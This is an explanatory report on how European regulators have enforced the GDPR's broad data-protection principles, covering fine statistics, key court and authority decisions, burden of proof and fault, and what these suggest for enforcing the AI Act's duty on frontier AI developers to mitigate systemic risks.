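# What GDPR principle enforcement reveals about enforcing open-ended duties on frontier AI developers

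## What is an open-ended duty, and how does the GDPR use one?

An open-ended duty is a legal duty that states an aim or a quality of conduct and leaves firms, regulators and courts to work out case by case what it requires. A specific rule sets its requirements in advance. Road traffic law uses both. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a specific rule, which drivers can check against the speedometer and a camera can enforce. "Drive with due care" is an open-ended duty. Its requirements depend on circumstances such as fog, ice and the nearness of a school, and a driver may not learn whether they met them until a court rules on a crash. The speed limit prohibits a careful driver from doing 75 on an empty motorway at dawn but allows a reckless one to do 65 in thick fog. The duty to drive with due care covers the driver in the fog, but it leaves all drivers less sure what the law requires of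 them.

The European Union relies on open-ended duties in two of its main laws on digital technology. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations use personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Its core is a list of broad principles, such as fairness and data minimisation. The AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the companies that build the most capable AI models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and the European Commission has been able to enforce that duty since 2 August 2026. Regulators have more than eight years' experience of enforcing the GDPR's principles and four months' with the AI Act's duty. How well the GDPR's record can guide enforcement of the AI Act depends partly on what open-ended duties need in order to work, which lawyers and economists were studying long before either law existed.

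### Who works out the content, and when

The usual starting point is *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis that calls an open-ended duty a "standard". It distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what conduct the law requires. With a rule, the lawmaker does the research and drafting before anyone acts. With a standard, everyone subject to it must estimate what a court or regulator would later decide, and the court or regulator must work out the answer properly when a case arrives. Rules therefore take more work to make, while standards take more work to follow and apply.

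Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper overall depends largely on how often the same situation comes up. Suppose that writing a rule costs R more than writing a standard, and that the rule saves s in legal advice and adjudication on each of n occasions. The rule is cheaper once n × s exceeds R. People drive on similar roads millions of times a day, so a numerical speed limit is worth the expense of writing it. When conduct is rare or varies greatly from case to case, a lawmaker writing rules would spend heavily on answers that nobody ever needs.

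Kaplow adds that people who can easily look up a rule are more likely to act on it than people who must guess at a standard whose content is settled only after they have acted. This matters more for enforcement than the arithmetic does. A standard may be easy for the legislature to write and still change little, because those bound by it find it too hard to work out what it means. Kaplow also separates vagueness from simplicity. The common criticism that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct applies mostly to simple rules. A more detailed speed limit, for example, could vary with the weather.

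Data protection does not fit this scheme neatly. Much of it is repetitive work in shops, schools and clinics, which favours rules, but new technologies keep producing uses of data that drafters did not foresee, which favours standards. Frontier AI looks better suited to standards on cost, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models. But a single release can reach many millions of people, so a mistake that a developer makes while it is still unclear what its duty requires may do great harm.

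### Dialogue, trust and the limits of punishment

Regulators can talk to firms to work out what a standard requires before a case arises. This possibility is central to *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008), a study of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. The FSA placed eleven broad Principles for Business above several thousand pages of rules and guidance. One principle required firms to treat their customers fairly.

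Black argues that precise wording creates legal certainty only up to a point, if at all. Very detailed rules leave gaps and contradict one another. A vague principle can be quite predictable if the regulator, the firms and the tribunals share an understanding of what it means. They build that understanding through "regulatory conversations", Black's term for repeated and reasoned exchanges about what a principle is for and how it applies. Firms must think through what the principle means for their own business, and the regulator must give clear guidance and enforce predictably.

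Open-ended duties appeal to regulators because they can be enforced against conduct that no specific rule covers, as in the FSA's case against Citigroup. Five traders in the bank's London office developed a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds. The traders then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days, but they broke no specific rule because no rule-maker had anticipated them. In 2005 the FSA acted on two principles alone, one on due care and diligence and the other on responsible organisation and risk management. It fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up profits of £9.96 million.

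The same flexibility allows a regulator to condemn conduct that it has long left alone. The FSA's predecessor took no action during years of pension sales, then used broadly worded duties to make firms review them, and critics accused it of changing the law after the fact. Any firm subject to a principle faces this "interpretive risk" that the regulator will reject its reading. Black thinks that harsh enforcement makes the risk intolerable. If a regulator punishes every infraction, firms demand precise instructions and detailed rules replace the principle, but if it never punishes, nobody takes the principle seriously. Black prefers that regulators negotiate first and escalate if a firm still does not comply.

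Firms' own habits can also make a principle less meaningful. Consultants sold broadly similar "treating customers fairly" systems across the financial industry, so a duty meant to encourage varied solutions may have pushed firms towards the same one. And once a compliance department treats a wrong reading as one more risk to manage, managers weigh the consequences of breaking the principle and ask whether they can get away with it, instead of whether it is right. These mechanisms are plausible rather than established, as Black acknowledged that there was not yet any detailed research on how firms had carried out the fairness initiative.

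All of this depends on trust. The regulator has to believe that firms are aiming at the purpose of the principle, and firms have to believe that the regulator will apply it predictably. Black's last and most serious paradox is that principles can help build this trust but cannot work unless a good deal of it already exists. The financial crisis ended the British experiment, at least in name. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, describes how principles-based regulation came to be seen as a light touch that relied too heavily on firms to behave responsibly, and how the FSA relaunched its approach as "outcome based regulation". Detailed rules did not do particularly well in the crisis either, so the episode is poor evidence for returning to them and better evidence against leaving firms to interpret a broad duty without close supervision.

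### The argument over frontier AI

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) bring this debate to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. They recommend that lawmakers start with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and make the law more specific as good practice emerges. Meanwhile, regulators and outside experts should closely monitor how developers comply, and lawmakers should urgently build up the regulators' expertise. Schuett and colleagues would choose between principles and rules separately for each requirement. For example, lawmakers can already list the information that a developer must report about a model, but a duty to prevent misuse should stay abstract because the techniques for preventing it keep changing.

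The recommendation rests on seven explicit assumptions. The first four are that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. The other three are that regulators lack expertise and information, that they can judge a company's practices more easily than they can prescribe them, and that the companies are rich enough to live with legal uncertainty. If any of these assumptions fails, the authors accept that a regime with more rules might be preferable.

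The assumption about incentives is the hardest to reconcile with Black's account. Black makes trust a condition of the whole approach, while Schuett and colleagues expect market pressure to make developers underinvest in safety. They concede that a company that can't be relied on to interpret a principle in good faith may just as easily game a rule. They propose relying on oversight instead of trust. A developer might have to submit a safety case before deployment, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might also work permanently in developers' offices.

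That remedy relies heavily on regulators whose expertise Schuett and colleagues describe as limited. It also depends on their claim that assessing safety practices is much easier than specifying them, for which they give limited support. A regulator who rejects a safety case must have some idea of what an adequate one contains, and in 2024 they thought a rigorous science of model evaluation was still far off. Their comparison with American nuclear regulation offers limited reassurance. Nuclear regulators started with specific rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, but they began with more expertise than the industry, an advantage that Schuett and colleagues point out AI regulators lack.

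### The seven principles of the GDPR

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out its principles for processing personal data. "Processing" covers almost anything an organisation can do with data, including collecting, storing, sharing and deleting them.

| Principle | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | Have a legal ground for using the data, treat people fairly and be open with them | A shop that records phone calls needs a legal ground for doing so and must tell its callers |
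| Purpose limitation | Collect data for stated purposes and do not use them in incompatible ways | A clinic that takes email addresses for appointment reminders may not sell them to advertisers |
| Data minimisation | Use only the data that the purpose needs | A newsletter has no need of its readers' dates of birth |
| Accuracy | Keep data correct and, where necessary, up to date | A credit agency must correct a debt that it recorded against the wrong person |
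| Storage limitation | Keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose needs | An employer may not keep rejected applicants' CVs for ever |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Keep data secure | A hospital must stop staff from browsing the files of patients they do not treat |
| Accountability | Comply with the other principles and be able to demonstrate it | A firm must be able to show how it decided how long to keep its data |

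Article 5 contains no numbers. It does not settle how many months an employer may keep a CV, or how much a shop must tell its callers. The European Union (2016) wrote more specific rules elsewhere in the same law. Article 33, for instance, gives an organisation 72 hours after discovering a data breach to notify the regulator, and lists what the notice must contain. Even this rule leaves some room for judgement, because the deadline applies "where feasible" and no notice is necessary if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

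The GDPR also provides for something like Black's regulatory conversations. Under Article 40, industry bodies may draft codes of conduct that spell out what "fair and transparent processing" means in their field, and submit them to a regulator for approval. Article 36 requires an organisation to consult the regulator before starting any processing that its own assessment shows would be high-risk without protective measures. If the regulator thinks the plan is unlawful, it must give written advice within eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases.

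### Fines, orders and the bodies behind them

Article 5 is binding, even though its language is general. It is one of the GDPR's 99 articles and, like the rest of an EU regulation, applies directly in every member state. The 173 recitals that precede the articles explain the law's purposes and create no duties of their own. Article 83(5) sets the maximum fine for breaching Article 5 at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. This is the higher of the law's two ceilings on fines, and part of what the Council of the EU calls "severe sanctions." The ceiling is €4 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion, and €20 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

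The maximum fine for missing the 72-hour deadline is only half as high. Article 83, as reproduced on deceptive.design, a website about manipulative interface design, sets this lower ceiling at €10 million or 2% of turnover and applies it to Articles 25 to 39, which include the duty to report a breach. Here EU legislators attached the heavier penalty to the vaguer duty, but they didn't do so consistently, since the security duty in Article 32 is about as open-ended as anything in Article 5 and falls under the lower ceiling.

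These duties fall mainly on the controller, the firm or body that decides why and how to process personal data. A cloud company that only stores the data on a controller's instructions is a processor and has narrower obligations. Data protection authorities enforce the duties. They are independent national regulators, such as Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) and Italy's Garante, that investigate complaints and impose fines.

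Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, the authority in the country of a firm's main EU establishment leads the firm's cross-border cases, so that the firm does not face a separate case in each country. Ireland leads cases against many of the large American technology companies because their main EU establishments are there. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all 27 countries' authorities sit, issues a binding decision. The Board also issues guidance on what the law requires.

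Authorities can issue corrective orders with or without a fine. An order may require a controller to change how it handles data, delete the data or stop processing altogether. It governs what the firm may do next rather than penalizing past conduct, and can easily cost a company more than a fine if its product depends on the data.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Schuett and colleagues give OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples, and summarise one of the AI Act's requirements for such companies as "to assess and mitigate systemic risks". Systemic risks are risks specific to the most capable models that could have a large-scale impact on the EU market, public health, safety, security or rights. "Mitigate" is open-ended in the same way as "fairly" in Article 5 of the GDPR. The duty sets no figure for how far a developer must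 reduce a risk, or for how sure it must be that it has done so.

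## What have firms been fined for under the GDPR's principles?

European authorities have imposed more than €6 billion in fines under the GDPR since 2018. It is hard to tell how much of that was for breaches of the Article 5 principles, because nobody publishes a complete list of fines and authorities often cite Article 5 alongside a more specific article that the firm has broken.

### The totals and what they leave out

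The law firm CMS publishes the most widely used list of GDPR fines. Its *Numbers and Figures* (2026) reports 2,685 fines with full details up to 1 March 2026, worth €6.11 billion, and 3,062 fines when entries without a date or an amount are included. By June, the online version, the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, listed 3,195 cases and €6.31 billion in fines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that another law firm, DLA Piper, put the total at about €7.1 billion in January 2026. Most of the difference is probably due to a €746 million fine against Amazon, which DLA Piper had counted before a Luxembourg court set it aside in March 2026. CMS has dropped that fine from its list of the largest fines.

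Both firms can count only what authorities disclose. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) notes that some authorities keep fines confidential, that successful appeals may alter the totals, and that the French figures mix GDPR fines with fines under other privacy rules. The official table for 2025 in the EDPB's annual report (2026) adds up to 2,161 fines worth €1.16 billion. CMS's tracker held just over 330 fines for the same year, with almost the same total value, according to *GDPR breaches led to over €1B in fines in 2025* (2026), an analysis by Surfshark, which sells privacy software. The tracker therefore misses about five in six fines, but the missing fines account for very little of the total value.

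Many of the missing fines are small and come from countries that publish little. Germany and Slovakia issued nearly half of the fines in the EDPB's table, and the average Slovak fine was below €900. In a 2025 study summarised by Surfshark, Baquero and colleagues graded 23 authorities on how fully they disclose their fines, and both countries ranked near the bottom. Spain ranked near the top, which helps to explain why 1,048 of the fines on CMS's list are Spanish. More than 80 of those went to one telecoms company. A single €530 million fine against TikTok made up 46% of the total value of fines in the EDPB's table for 2025. The number of published fines therefore mostly reflects small cases in countries that disclose more, while the total value mostly reflects a few cases against very large platforms.

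Most cases end without a fine. The Austrian campaign group noyb, which brings privacy complaints across Europe, calculated from EDPB statistics that 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 led to one. The rates in noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) range from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.26% in Ireland and 0.03% in the Netherlands. These figures cover both complaints and investigations that authorities opened themselves, including complaints without merit and cases that ended in an order or a settlement. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 proceedings and carried out 244 inspections in 2025, and PPC Land's *Portugal's data watchdog issued just 2 fines in all of 2025* (2026) puts the resulting penalties at €47,000.

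noyb blames a lack of will, and points out that Spain issued 3.7 million speeding tickets in 2022 but only 378 data protection fines, against 15,128 complaints. The comparison is a little unfair, since a speed limit is a specific rule and much of the GDPR is open-ended. It works better for the plain breaches that noyb has in mind, such as a company ignoring a request from someone who wants to see their own data. Money and temperament also play a part. A review of the research, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), describes interviews in which case officers at Britain's authority explained that tight resources shaped their priorities and that they preferred cooperation to confrontation.

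### Article 5 as a catch-all

By March 2025, CMS had classed 644 of 2,245 fines, or 29%, as "non-compliance with general data processing principles". These fines averaged €3.8 million, more than those in any other large category. A year later, breaching the principles was still the second most common reason for a fine, behind processing data without a legal ground. Solicitors Journal's *GDPR fines surge as France, U.K. lead* (2026) reports 849 fines for processing without a legal ground.

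CMS's *Executive Summary* (2025) warns against concluding that nearly a third of GDPR fines punish breaches of open-ended duties. It calls Article 5 a "catch-all provision" because the principles cover everything that the more specific articles spell out. For example, a clinic that protects its patient records with a weak password breaches both the security duty in Article 32 and the integrity and confidentiality principle. An authority can cite both without considering what the principle adds.

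The way CMS sorts fines makes this worse. Saemann, Theis and colleagues obtained the sorting key for their study of 856 fines up to September 2021, *Investigating GDPR Fines in the Light of Data Flows* (2022). CMS puts each fine into one of nine categories, according to the breach that contributed most. Article 5 appears in the "principles" category, but also in the categories for missing legal grounds and poor security. The "principles" category also includes breaches of two separate duties, Article 30 on keeping records and Article 35 on assessing risks in advance. So the 29% leaves out some fines that cite Article 5 and includes fines that need not rest on it.

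The largest fines show that a fine's category depends heavily on the person filling in the form. CMS files Meta's €1.2 billion fine and TikTok's €530 million fine, both for sending Europeans' data abroad, under missing legal grounds. It files Uber's €290 million fine, for sending drivers' data to the United States, under principles. In the commentary to its 2026 edition, CMS attributes a rise in the average fine for principles to TikTok's recent fine, although its own table lists that fine under missing legal grounds. The 2025 average for principles, €3.8 million, also depends on a single case, because it included the Amazon fine that the Luxembourg court has since set aside. Without it, the average falls to about €2.6 million, below the €2.9 million average for missing legal grounds.

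Researchers who counted the articles cited in the decisions themselves had a similar problem. *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (Ruohonen and Hjerppe, 2020) examined 294 decisions up to September 2020 and found that 67% cited Article 5, Article 6 or both. Article 6 lists the six legal grounds for processing, such as consent and contract, and is much more specific than Article 5, so this figure reveals little about the principles alone. In an earlier paper by the same pair, *Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines* (2020), the two articles made up 87% of all 252 references in 154 cases. By contrast, *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) found that only 205 of 4,206 decisions from the law's first five years cited the right to erasure, a specific right in Article 17.

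Ruohonen and Hjerppe also tested whether fines were larger when regulators cited some articles rather than others. They used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how far each factor accounts for the size of a fine. The articles cited explained about 14% of the variation. Adding the year, the country and the type of organisation raised this to 51%, mostly because of the year and country. Citing Article 5 made little difference to the amount. The sample drew heavily on Spanish cases, under-represented Germany and predated the very large fines, so the result describes ordinary cases in the early years. Most of those fines were between about €400 and €163,000.

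Classifying fines by conduct tells us more than classifying them by GDPR article. Saemann and colleagues read summaries of the 856 fines in their dataset and found processing without a legal ground in 48% of them and unauthorised disclosure of data in 26%. Purely organisational faults, such as having no policy or ignoring an existing one, led to 47% of the fines, while purely technical faults led to only 8%. They could identify what had prompted the investigation in 247 cases, and in 111 of these personal data had become public. Authorities have mostly punished ordinary failures, often ones that people outside the firm could see.

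### Cases that rested on a principle alone

Only decisions that no specific article would have been enough to support show what can be enforced through the principles alone. Two Danish cases in the EDPB's selection for 2025 come close to this. ILVA, a furniture chain, had kept the details of some 350,000 former customers in an old system without setting a date for deleting them. The courts fined it for breaching the storage limitation principle, and the final fine was about €200,700. ILVA could have foreseen this without a fixed time limit, since a firm can know that it must delete old records at some point without knowing exactly when.

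DR, the Danish public broadcaster, required viewers to create an account before streaming its programmes. The Danish authority accepted the accounts but objected that DR also required viewers' names, which it did not need to set up the accounts. The authority reprimanded DR for breaching data minimisation but did not fine it. DR could have found the problem by checking why it needed each piece of information on its form, though it could hardly have predicted that the authority would accept the accounts but object to the names.

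The EU Court of Justice also applied data minimisation to Meta's targeted advertising in *Schrems v Meta*, decided in October 2024. Maximilian Schrems, the founder of noyb, had sued Meta in Austria over its use of personal data for advertising. Meta combined data about people's activity on Facebook with data about them from other websites and apps. The Austrian supreme court asked whether data minimisation limited this practice. The Court replied that a platform may not use all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising without any time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. The ruling interpreted Article 5 and imposed no fine.

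The ruling settles the extreme case and leaves most others open. Meta could reasonably have foreseen that using all its data indefinitely would be hard to reconcile with a duty to use only necessary data. But it still cannot tell from the judgment whether it may use six months or two years of browsing history. National courts have to decide that on the facts. In both this case and ILVA, the principle caught a firm that had set no limit at all, so nobody had to decide where the proper limit lay.

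### Principles applied with a specific article

More often, regulators cite a principle together with a specific article, and sometimes the principle isn't needed. In December 2025 Croatia's authority fined a bank €1.5 million because its mobile app scanned customers' phones and sent the bank a list of the other apps installed on them. The bank had no legal ground for collecting these lists from 433,922 people. According to the EDPB's summary, the authority relied on both Article 6 and the lawfulness principle, but Article 6 would have sufficed. In security cases, Finland's authority likewise cited the security principle alongside Article 32 when it fined a pharmacy €1.1 million over tracking technology on its website and a bank €1.8 million over a weakness in its login service. Such fines appear in every country covered by DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey January 2026* (2026).

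The case against Amazon's French warehouses relied more on the principle. Workers carried scanners that recorded each task. Amazon used the readings to calculate, among other things, whether a worker had shelved an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, whether a scanner had gone unused for ten minutes or more, and whether there had been shorter breaks of one to ten minutes. It kept the data and the resulting statistics on every worker for 31 days. In December 2023 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon €32 million. Amazon rejected the findings.

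The CNIL held that Amazon had no legal ground under Article 6 for those three measures, because they pressed workers to justify even brief interruptions. It applied data minimisation separately, to Amazon's storage of a month of detailed readings. The CNIL accepted that supervisors might need live data to help a worker in difficulty or to move staff around. But it found that they did not need every reading from the past month to plan shifts and appraise workers, because weekly summaries would have been enough. The principle required Amazon to compare the data it held with the least detailed data that would serve each purpose. Amazon could have known that it had to make this comparison, but it could not have looked up the answer, since no text specified that 31 days of readings was too much or that weekly summaries were enough.

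The *Mousse* case shows that such a comparison can be uncertain even when the data are trivial. SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". Mousse, an association that campaigns against discrimination, complained to the CNIL that the company did not need this information. The CNIL found no breach and closed the complaint in 2021. The EU Court of Justice took the opposite view in January 2025. It read data minimisation together with the legal grounds in Article 6 and held that a customer's title is not indispensable to a contract for rail travel, because the company could address everyone with a neutral greeting.

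SNCF Connect could not have known this beforehand, because the regulator responsible for telling it what the principle meant had examined the same form and found nothing wrong. Nine months after the Court's ruling, the Danish authority reprimanded DR for requiring names. Firms designing sign-up pages now have a much better idea of what minimisation requires than they did in 2021, but they learned it through one complainant's persistence rather than from the wording of Article 5.

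### What fairness added

The rest of the GDPR clarifies fairness less than any other principle. Article 6 sets out when processing is lawful, and Articles 12 to 14 explain how to make it transparent, but Maynard and Harrington point out in *It's just not fair! The ambiguity of GDPR fairness principle* that the law offers very little on when processing is fair. Häuselmann and Custers (2024) add in *Substantive fairness in the GDPR* that the GDPR mostly treats processing as fair if the firm has followed the procedures. They argue that this leaves a gap, since a firm can follow every procedure and still treat people unfairly. The EDPB tries to fill that gap in its best-known fairness decisions.

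When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Meta asked Facebook and Instagram users to accept new terms of service. It then treated personalised advertising as part of that contract, so that it did not need to ask for consent. noyb filed complaints the day the GDPR took effect. Ireland's DPC, the lead authority, concluded in its draft decisions that Meta had explained its legal ground badly but could in principle rely on a contract. Other authorities objected, and in December 2022 the EDPB ruled that Meta could not rely on a contract for personalised advertising. The following month, the DPC announced fines of €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram.

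The EDPB also required the DPC to add a finding of unfairness, at the request of the Italian authority. It held that fairness is separate from lawfulness and transparency and concerns the balance of power between a firm and the people whose data it uses. Meta had given users a false impression of why it was entitled to their data. Users had to accept the service as it was or leave it, had few comparable alternatives and could not opt out of the advertising. The EDPB reasoned that these facts together put users at a systematic disadvantage.

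This is a substantial reading of the word "fairly", but it had little practical effect in these two cases. Every fact behind the unfairness also supported a finding that Meta had broken the rules on transparency or legal grounds, and the DPC assigned the fines to those breaches. Meta also could not easily have foreseen the result. The EDPB did not finalise its guidance on contracts with online services until October 2019, and Meta's lead regulator read the law on contracts much as Meta did. A careful lawyer in 2018 might have warned that burying the legal ground in the terms of service was risky, but would have needed unusual foresight to predict a separate breach of fairness.

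The 2023 TikTok decision applied the fairness principle to conduct that the GDPR's specific articles describe less well. It concerned the app's treatment of children aged 13 to 17 in the second half of 2020. When a child signed up, a pop-up offered a choice between making the account private and pressing "Skip", which left it public. A second pop-up, shown before the child posted a first video, had "Post Now" in bold, dark text on the right and "Cancel" in paler text. A child who wanted to keep the video private had to press "Cancel" and then find the privacy settings.

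In its draft decision, the DPC made no finding of unfairness on this point. Berlin's authority objected, and the EDPB agreed that both pop-ups nudged children towards the less private option. On this reading, fairness requires a firm to present choices about personal data neutrally and not to make the protective option harder to reach. A firm can breach that requirement even if a child fully understands both buttons, because the design can still influence which one the child presses.

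The DPC fined TikTok €345 million for public-by-default accounts, a feature that let an adult link to a child's account without TikTok checking that the adult was a parent, and unclear information. For the accounts and the linking feature, it relied on both a principle and Article 25, which requires firms to build data protection into their products. None of the fine was for the pop-ups. The DPC found them unfair and ordered TikTok to remove the manipulative design. That order may be more useful than a fine when a company's product is a sequence of screens, but the case doesn't show how much an authority would fine a firm for unfairness alone.

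TikTok had more warning than Meta. In October 2020, after a public draft in 2019, the EDPB adopted guidelines on data protection by design that listed avoiding deception and manipulation among the elements of fairness. But it did not publish a draft of its detailed guidance on manipulative design in social media, which included examples of the kind of screen TikTok used, until March 2022. TikTok could have known that tricking children was unfair, but it was less clear in 2020 that a bold button counted as a trick. TikTok and Meta have both asked the EU's General Court to annul the EDPB's decisions, and the EDPB's annual report lists these cases as still open.

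### Failing to show compliance

Unlike the other principles, accountability can be breached without anyone proving that a firm misused data. In 2019 Greece's data protection authority fined PwC Business Solutions, part of the accounting group, €150,000 over its handling of employees' data. The company had asked staff for consent, although employees can rarely refuse their employer freely and the company was relying on other legal grounds. It could not produce an internal record of how it had chosen its legal ground. It had also got employees to sign a statement that the data it held on them were relevant to their work.

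The Greek authority treated that statement as an attempt to pass the burden of proof to the employees. It found breaches of accountability and of lawfulness, fairness and transparency. Accountability required the company to work out its own justification and keep evidence of it, and no one else's signature could relieve it of that duty. Article 5(2) already set out the duty in general terms, so PwC had fair notice of it, even if few firms in the GDPR's first year knew how much paperwork an authority would expect.

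A missing record mattered even more in a French case. In August 2023, after a run of thefts, the Paris department store Samaritaine hid cameras disguised as smoke detectors in its stockrooms. The cameras also recorded sound. The CNIL accepted that an employer may secretly film staff for a limited time in exceptional circumstances if it first weighs the need for the cameras against the intrusion. Samaritaine had no such written analysis, and it told its data protection officer, who advises on compliance, only after installing the cameras. The CNIL fined the store €100,000 in September 2025. The breaches in the EDPB's summary include collecting unnecessary data and violating the "principle of liability", evidently a translation of accountability.

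Some filming might therefore have been lawful if Samaritaine had documented an assessment beforehand. This makes breaches of accountability the easiest to foresee. The store could not be sure that the CNIL would accept its reasons for hiding the cameras, but it knew whether it had written them down. The weakness of the principle is that a well-advised firm can write an analysis for almost anything, and the authority then has to judge the reasoning.

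The duty to show compliance is most concrete when an article specifies what a firm must show. Article 7 requires a firm that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person gave it. Infobel, a Belgian data broker, resold personal data for marketing and could not demonstrate valid consent. Belgium's authority fined it €40,000 in November 2025, and Infobel has appealed. CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026) reports the same failure to demonstrate consent in several finance and insurance cases. The fine may be the smaller part of the penalty for a data broker, since the authority also ordered Infobel to erase the data for which it had no valid legal ground and to tell the buyers that the ground it had claimed was invalid.

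## How does a regulator prove a breach and set the fine?

Anyone who thinks a firm has misused their data may complain to a data protection authority, which can also open an inquiry without a complaint. The authority can demand documents and inspect premises, although national law may require a judge's permission to inspect. A firm that refuses access risks a fine under the GDPR's higher ceiling. The authority must hear the firm before acting against it. Its decision must be in writing, give reasons and mention the right to challenge it. In a cross-border case, the other authorities concerned have four weeks to object to the lead authority's draft before the decision is final.

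An inquiry into Deutsche Wohnen, a Berlin property company with about 163,000 homes, took more than two years, although it had no cross-border stage. *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), a judgment of the EU Court of Justice, sets out the facts. In June 2017 the Berlin authority inspected the company and found an electronic archive of tenants' records, including tax and health insurance data. The inspectors could not tell whether the company needed the records or had a way to ensure that it erased old ones. The authority asked it to erase them by the end of the year. Deutsche Wohnen replied that technical and legal obstacles made this impossible, and later said that it would introduce a new storage system.

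When the authority returned in March 2019, Deutsche Wohnen had shut down the old archive but had not moved the data. In October the authority fined the company €14.385 million. The authority found that it had intentionally failed to arrange for regular erasure since the GDPR took effect, which breached Article 25 on data protection by design and several principles, including data minimisation and storage limitation. The authority added 15 fines of €3,000 to €17,000 for processing without a legal ground. The company had known of the authority's objection for eleven months before the GDPR applied.

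### Who has to prove what

The accuser normally has to prove the accusation, but the GDPR's accountability principle puts much of that burden on the controller, as the CJEU explained in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023). In July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the national revenue agency's systems and published the data of more than six million people. Several hundred of them sued. One woman claimed about €510 for her fear that someone would misuse her data, and lost at first because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

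The Court of Justice held that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate, rather than the claimant having to prove it was not. It based this on the accountability principle and on Articles 24 and 32, which require protective measures. An outsider can rarely see how an organisation protects its systems, and the Court reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if the claimant had the burden of proof.

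But the Court also refused to treat the hack itself as proof of poor security. The GDPR requires firms to "mitigate" the risk of a breach, not eliminate it, and the AI Act uses the same verb for systemic risk. If every successful attack proved a violation, a controller's right to show that it had taken appropriate measures would be useless.

National courts must therefore examine the measures in two stages. They first identify the risks that the processing created and how likely and severe they were, then ask whether the measures suited those risks, given the available technology and the cost. A court has to look beyond the controller's intentions to what it did, how it applied its measures and what effect they had. Courts need not always order an expert's report, and a report cannot automatically settle the matter.

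This was a claim for damages, so the Court did not rule on the burden of proof when an authority imposes a fine. But it described the controller's burden as "a rule of general application" and derived the rule from articles that authorities routinely enforce. An authority can reasonably begin by asking a firm for its analysis, and a firm with nothing to produce may lose on that point alone, as PwC did in Greece. Producing an analysis meets only the first part of the firm's burden, because the authority can still find the reasoning poor or the measures ineffective.

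### No fine without fault

Proof of a breach is enough for an order or a reprimand, but a fine also requires fault, meaning intention or negligence. The Court of Justice established this on 5 December 2023 in *Deutsche Wohnen* and *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras*, a Lithuanian case about a mobile app. The Court rejected the argument by Germany, Estonia, Norway and the Council of the EU that the GDPR left each country free to allow fines without fault. Article 83 lists "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement" among the factors an authority must weigh, and none of them suggests liability without wrongdoing. Different national rules would also have distorted competition between firms.

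The Court set a fairly low threshold, borrowed from competition law. An authority may fine a controller that "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not the controller realised that it was breaking the GDPR. The managers need not have acted or even known about the conduct. A company answers for anyone who acts on its behalf in the course of its business, and the authority does not have to identify the person responsible. A Berlin court had ended the case against Deutsche Wohnen on the ground that German law required a finding against an individual representative. The Court of Justice held that national law may not impose that condition.

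A controller can also be fined for processing that it hired someone else to do. According to the official notice of the Lithuanian ruling, the CJEU's *Case C-683/21, Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2024), a controller is answerable for its processor unless the processor used the data for its own purposes, departed from the arrangements the controller had set, or acted in a way that the controller could not reasonably be thought to have agreed to.

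Fault, meaning intent or negligence, is easy to establish in ordinary cases. The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) give examples of both. A firm probably acts intentionally if its top managers authorise unlawful processing or if it ignores its data protection officer's advice. Failing to adopt a policy, follow an existing one or install updates on time suggests negligence. Missing documentation can therefore help to prove both the breach and the fault.

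The requirement to show fault matters more when the meaning of a principle is unsettled. If the French authority had fined SNCF Connect after the Court of Justice rejected the company's rule that customers must choose a title, the company could have replied that the authority had cleared the form in 2021. An authority would struggle to argue that a firm "could not be unaware" of a breach that the authority itself had missed. Authorities also have to assess fault, and a court overturned Amazon's fine because Luxembourg's authority had not done so.

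### Whose turnover counts

For a subsidiary, a maximum fine of 4% of turnover could mean 4% of its own turnover or of the whole group's. The question reached the Court of Justice through the case of ILVA, a Danish furniture chain in the Lars Larsen Group that had kept former customers' details for too long. In Denmark, courts impose GDPR fines as criminal penalties. Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups* reports that the prosecutor asked for 1.5 million kroner based on the group's turnover, but the lower court imposed 100,000 based on ILVA's own.

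In *ILVA A/S* (2025), the CJEU held that the maximum fine is based on the turnover of the whole "undertaking", which, as in competition law, means an economic unit that may consist of several companies. McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the "undertaking"* points out that the concept also matters below the maximum, because an authority or court must consider the real economic capacity of the firm it is fining. ILVA's eventual fine was close to what the prosecutor had requested.

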